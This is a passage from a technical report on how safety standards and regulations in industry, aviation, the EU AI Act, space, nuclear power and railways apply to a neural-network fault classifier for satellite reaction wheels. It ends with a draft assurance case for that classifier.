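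The failure probability used to assign a SIL applies to the whole safety function, so a network's record of detecting 300 independent faults without a miss is not enough on its own to qualify for SIL 2. In the earlier example of a classifier's warning, the sensor and the person alone brought the failure rate to about 12%, which is too high even for SIL 1.

The probabilities also describe random hardware failures, whereas a network's errors are systematic, since the same window always gets the same wrong grade. IEC 61508 addresses systematic errors by prescribing development methods, including formal verification, which become stricter at higher levels. The catalogue summary of the draft specification DTS 42119-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists IEC 61508 and the railway standard EN 50128 among the standards that recommend formal verification for safety-critical software. But these recommendations were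 written for conventional programs, and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

IEC 61511 does not cover neural networks for trips, but it lets engineers credit a protection layer in the plant's ordinary control system with up to a tenfold reduction in risk. That cap would normally apply to a classifier's warning, and proving the classifier robust would not raise it. Strict limits on the classifier are therefore already standard practice in process plants.

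### International guidance on neural networks

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), comes closest to making the case for proof. It sets out how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. According to its introduction, statistics can demonstrate robustness, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis. The standard presents formal methods as a complement to other methods and does not require them for any particular use.

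Under this standard, the developer describes the network's domain, meaning its possible inputs, by attributes of the environment. In an example about face detection, the attributes include the size of the face and the camera angle. For a reaction wheel, they might be the ranges of speed and temperature and the share of missing readings. The standard covers four kinds of property, including stability, which corresponds to local robustness. It also covers robustness after deployment.

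A standard that covers every kind of neural network cannot specify how much sensor drift a wheel classifier should withstand. Two developers could both follow it, one proving robustness to changes of 0.001 and the other to changes of 0.1. The introduction's description of formal methods as "still applicable to all types of neural networks" is optimistic, given how little evidence there is for large recurrent networks.

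ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, contains advice but no requirements. It distinguishes AI that is part of a safety function, AI that can affect one indirectly, and AI that cannot affect one because the designers have separated the two. A classifier that only advises maintenance staff belongs in the last group if a separate trip protects the machine. But if staff use the classifier's grades to postpone inspections of the trip, the classifier can affect the safety function. ISO and IEC later began work on a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to contain requirements.

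Fink and colleagues read ISO/IEC 24029, TR 5469 and the automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800 as recommending formal methods for high-risk systems. They describe a workflow in which a safety engineer states a requirement, a control engineer makes it specific and a formal-methods expert translates it for a verifier. For the reaction wheels, the safety engineer might require that every urgent fault be reported to the ground station. The control engineer could turn this into a rule that a D3 series with a scale error of up to 2% never gets a grade below level 2. The expert would then write that rule as a query for the verifier, and the three would probably have to repeat the process several times.

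### Aviation

Aviation has the most detailed proposals for machine learning. Engineers assign each aircraft function a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. Level C applies to major failures and level D to minor ones.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing ED-324/ARP6983, which covers how to develop and assure aeronautical systems that use machine learning. Their August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. No sign of publication had appeared by early December. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow by the end of June 2027.

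The first issue will apply only at level C or below, and only to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change in service. The reaction-wheel networks were trained this way. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the working group could not agree on guidance for levels A and B.

The draft treats a model and the data processing it needs as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. For the reaction wheels, that unit would include the code that finds changepoints and builds histograms, so a proof about the two networks would cover only part of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to check whether the model still performs as trained within the larger system. The draft also provides for formal methods, and EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) announces a video about them.

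The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA's responses were still pending on 10 September. A planned second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the expected date for it, but EASA had not published it as of September.

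EASA's proposal combines elements of all three views. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says developers would have to define an operating domain, verify performance and robustness, and monitor the system in service. These requirements are similar to those on the Robustness Card. EASA would also limit how critical an AI system's function may be at first, and would not allow the system to keep learning during operation.

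EASA sets out its technical expectations in a concept paper, which it describes as a first set of objectives and not definitive guidance. Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue would add coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, which matter little for most fault classifiers.

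The objectives relevant to robustness, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize them, require developers to choose suitable performance measures, test the model on independent data and show that it tolerates small disturbances. Developers must also give a quantifiable bound on how well the model generalizes and show that converting it for the on-board computer does not degrade it. They can combine tests with theoretical analysis, and EASA is still exploring formal methods as one way to comply. The objectives set no minimum robustness. A developer could offer a figure like the 0.57% bound on missed class D faults, which comes from about 525 error-free series, but that bound holds only for new series from the same simulator.

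EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes MLEAP, a two-year research project that the EU's Horizon Europe programme funded and EASA managed. The project assessed methods and tools for robustness, among other topics, and its findings inform the concept paper and the rulemaking. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they verified robustness but does not say what answer would be good enough.

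According to the same paper, an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. In maintenance, a mechanic can check every alarm from a fault classifier, but can check a "normal" grade only by inspecting the machine. The exemption therefore suits a classifier that adds alarms to a fixed inspection programme better than one that replaces inspections. EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

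The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function, in which the pilot always decides, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would show compliance. The network had to meet the usual assurance requirements in full, even though it was only part of a larger system.

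The FAA has told industry that it expects evidence on six characteristics of a trained model, including its expected error and its sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input is disturbed). Applicants set the requirements for each characteristic themselves, then show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 focuses more on the development process than on the finished system.

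*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report from June 2026, assesses run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches a complex component and a simpler backup takes over if necessary. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, along with more research on real-time monitoring, but these recommendations do not bind applicants.

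Section MG 15 of the FAA's Advisory Circular 29-2C already covers helicopter HUMS functions that add to or replace accepted maintenance tasks. It calls for direct evidence that the function works, such as service experience or tests with deliberately damaged parts, which is similar to the argument for realistic testing. If missing a cracked gear could destroy the helicopter, a classifier that replaced the inspection for cracks would probably need an assurance level above C. However robust it was, it would then fall outside the scope of the first issue of ED-324.

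### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems. A fault classifier can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. It can also be high-risk under Annex III if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, which covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Not every AI system in these sectors is high-risk (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

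Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimization or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

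Suppose a waterworks uses a classifier to schedule pump repairs more cheaply. If separate automatic shutdowns and regular inspections still protect people, the classifier is probably not a safety component. If the waterworks cancels the inspections because the classifier reports "normal", a missed fault could endanger people, and the same software might count as high-risk. Limiting the classifier's role can reduce the legal burden as well as the danger.

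The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules:

| Monitored machine | Legal route | Application date |
|---|---|---|
| Pump in a public water supply | Critical infrastructure, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Lift | Product law, Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory machine | Machinery regulation, Annex I, Section B | Separate rules, due by 2 August 2028 |

Most of the AI Act will not apply directly to factory machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead requires the European Commission to write the high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation. Satellites and refineries are not on the list of critical infrastructure, so the reaction-wheel classifier is probably not high-risk under the Act.

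Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Providers can achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. They must also protect systems against inputs designed to cause mistakes, where that risk is relevant. The article does not mention formal verification or set a numerical limit.

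Providers must also state the system's accuracy and the relevant accuracy measures in the instructions. For a system that grades faults, these measures would surely include accuracy at each urgency level, but the article does not state this explicitly. A provider might advertise the reaction-wheel classifier's 99.6% sensitivity for detecting faults and omit that it grades 85.6% of D3 faults correctly.

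Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. Once the EU has adopted a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The amendment requires the Commission to request the necessary standards without undue delay. It also lets the Commission limit some requirements, including those of Article 15, for products such as lifts if existing law protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide, so lift makers do not yet know exactly what they will have to show.

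For most operators, the rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the application date. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the regulation does not define a significant change. It is therefore unclear whether retraining a fault classifier on new data would count.

### Space, nuclear power and railways

Guidance specific to condition monitoring is scarce in these sectors. The European space standards body, ECSS, published a machine learning handbook in 2024, but ECSS handbooks contain no requirements. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026), a research project's publication rather than a standard, covers AI on board spacecraft and on the ground. In practice, a satellite's customer and manufacturer would have to agree on what evidence they need.

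The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles for AI in 2024. The principles are general and set no robustness test for a classifier that monitors pumps or valves. For railways, the two-part European standard EN 15437 covers monitoring axle bearings, both from the track and on board. It was written for temperature measurement and predates the current use of neural networks, so it would help an engineer specify the sensor more than the classifier.

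### An assurance case for the reaction-wheel classifier

With no fixed threshold to meet, a developer has to argue that the evidence is good enough for a particular use. An assurance case sets out that argument claim by claim. Suppose the proposed use is that the ground station treats the classifier's grades as advice on when to examine a wheel, while the satellite keeps its existing fault-handling software. The case might then look like this:

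| Claim | Published evidence | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The developers understand the hazards of a wrong grade | Longuet and colleagues give priority to avoiding missed faults | A time scale for each urgency level and the likely loss if staff act too late |
| The operating domain covers the wheel's actual use | A physical friction model and simulated operation | Limits for speed, temperature and lubricant age, with checks in service |
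| The data represent real wheels | 5,221 labelled series from a high-fidelity simulator | Labelled series from real wheels, including wheels with two faults |
| The grades are accurate at every urgency level | Sensitivity of 79.7% to 100% for the twelve fault grades | A required minimum for each level, and many more normal series to measure false alarms |
| Realistic disturbances rarely change the grade | Marabou's results for faults C and D, including three proved regions | Guaranteed limits on what preprocessing can produce, tests for faults A and B, and measured sensor errors |
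| The on-board program gives the same grades | A companion algorithm designed to run on board in about 0.1 seconds | A comparison of scores on the flight computer |
| Monitoring catches unfamiliar inputs and drift | The proved regions could serve as a partial monitor | Tests with fault classes left out of training, and limits for drift warnings |
| A wrong grade will not cost the mission | Satellites commonly carry a spare wheel | Procedures for each grade, trials with operators and a tested independent safeguard |

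The accuracy claim is stronger for detecting urgent faults than for grading them. If the developers kept 60% of the labelled series for validation, about 645 of those series had a level 3 fault. The classifier graded none of them as normal, which supports a miss rate below about 0.5% in the simulator. But it graded about 25 of 175 D3 series as D2, so the true rate of under-grading could be as high as 19%.

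The cautious rule from the cost calculation, which treats every D2 grade as D3, would strengthen this part of the case without changing the network. Under that rule, none of the 175 D3 series would have received too low a level, which supports an under-grading rate below 1.7%.

None of the texts prescribes a kind of evidence for the robustness claim, so it can rest on a proof or on stress tests. A proof for a redesigned pipeline would support a claim about every disturbance in a stated set. Stress tests of the existing pipeline would be quicker but would support only a claim about how often such disturbances change the grade.

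Evidence about the on-board program should be the easiest to obtain, since the networks are tiny and the developers already have 5,221 series to run through both versions.

Real data will be much harder to get. ESA's records of the two XMM-Newton wheels with cage instability would be a useful start, if the readings are detailed enough for the classifier. But even if the classifier detected both faults, that would rule out only miss rates above about 78%. The developers would need to pool records from many satellites, and even then the cause of some failures would remain uncertain.

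The gaps in the last row are the most serious for automation. The published evidence could support a trial in which the classifier only advises and all existing checks continue, because a ground team can examine one false alarm about every two days. That evidence is too weak to justify letting the software rest a wheel by itself, since it would soon rest healthy wheels and leave the satellite working without its spare.
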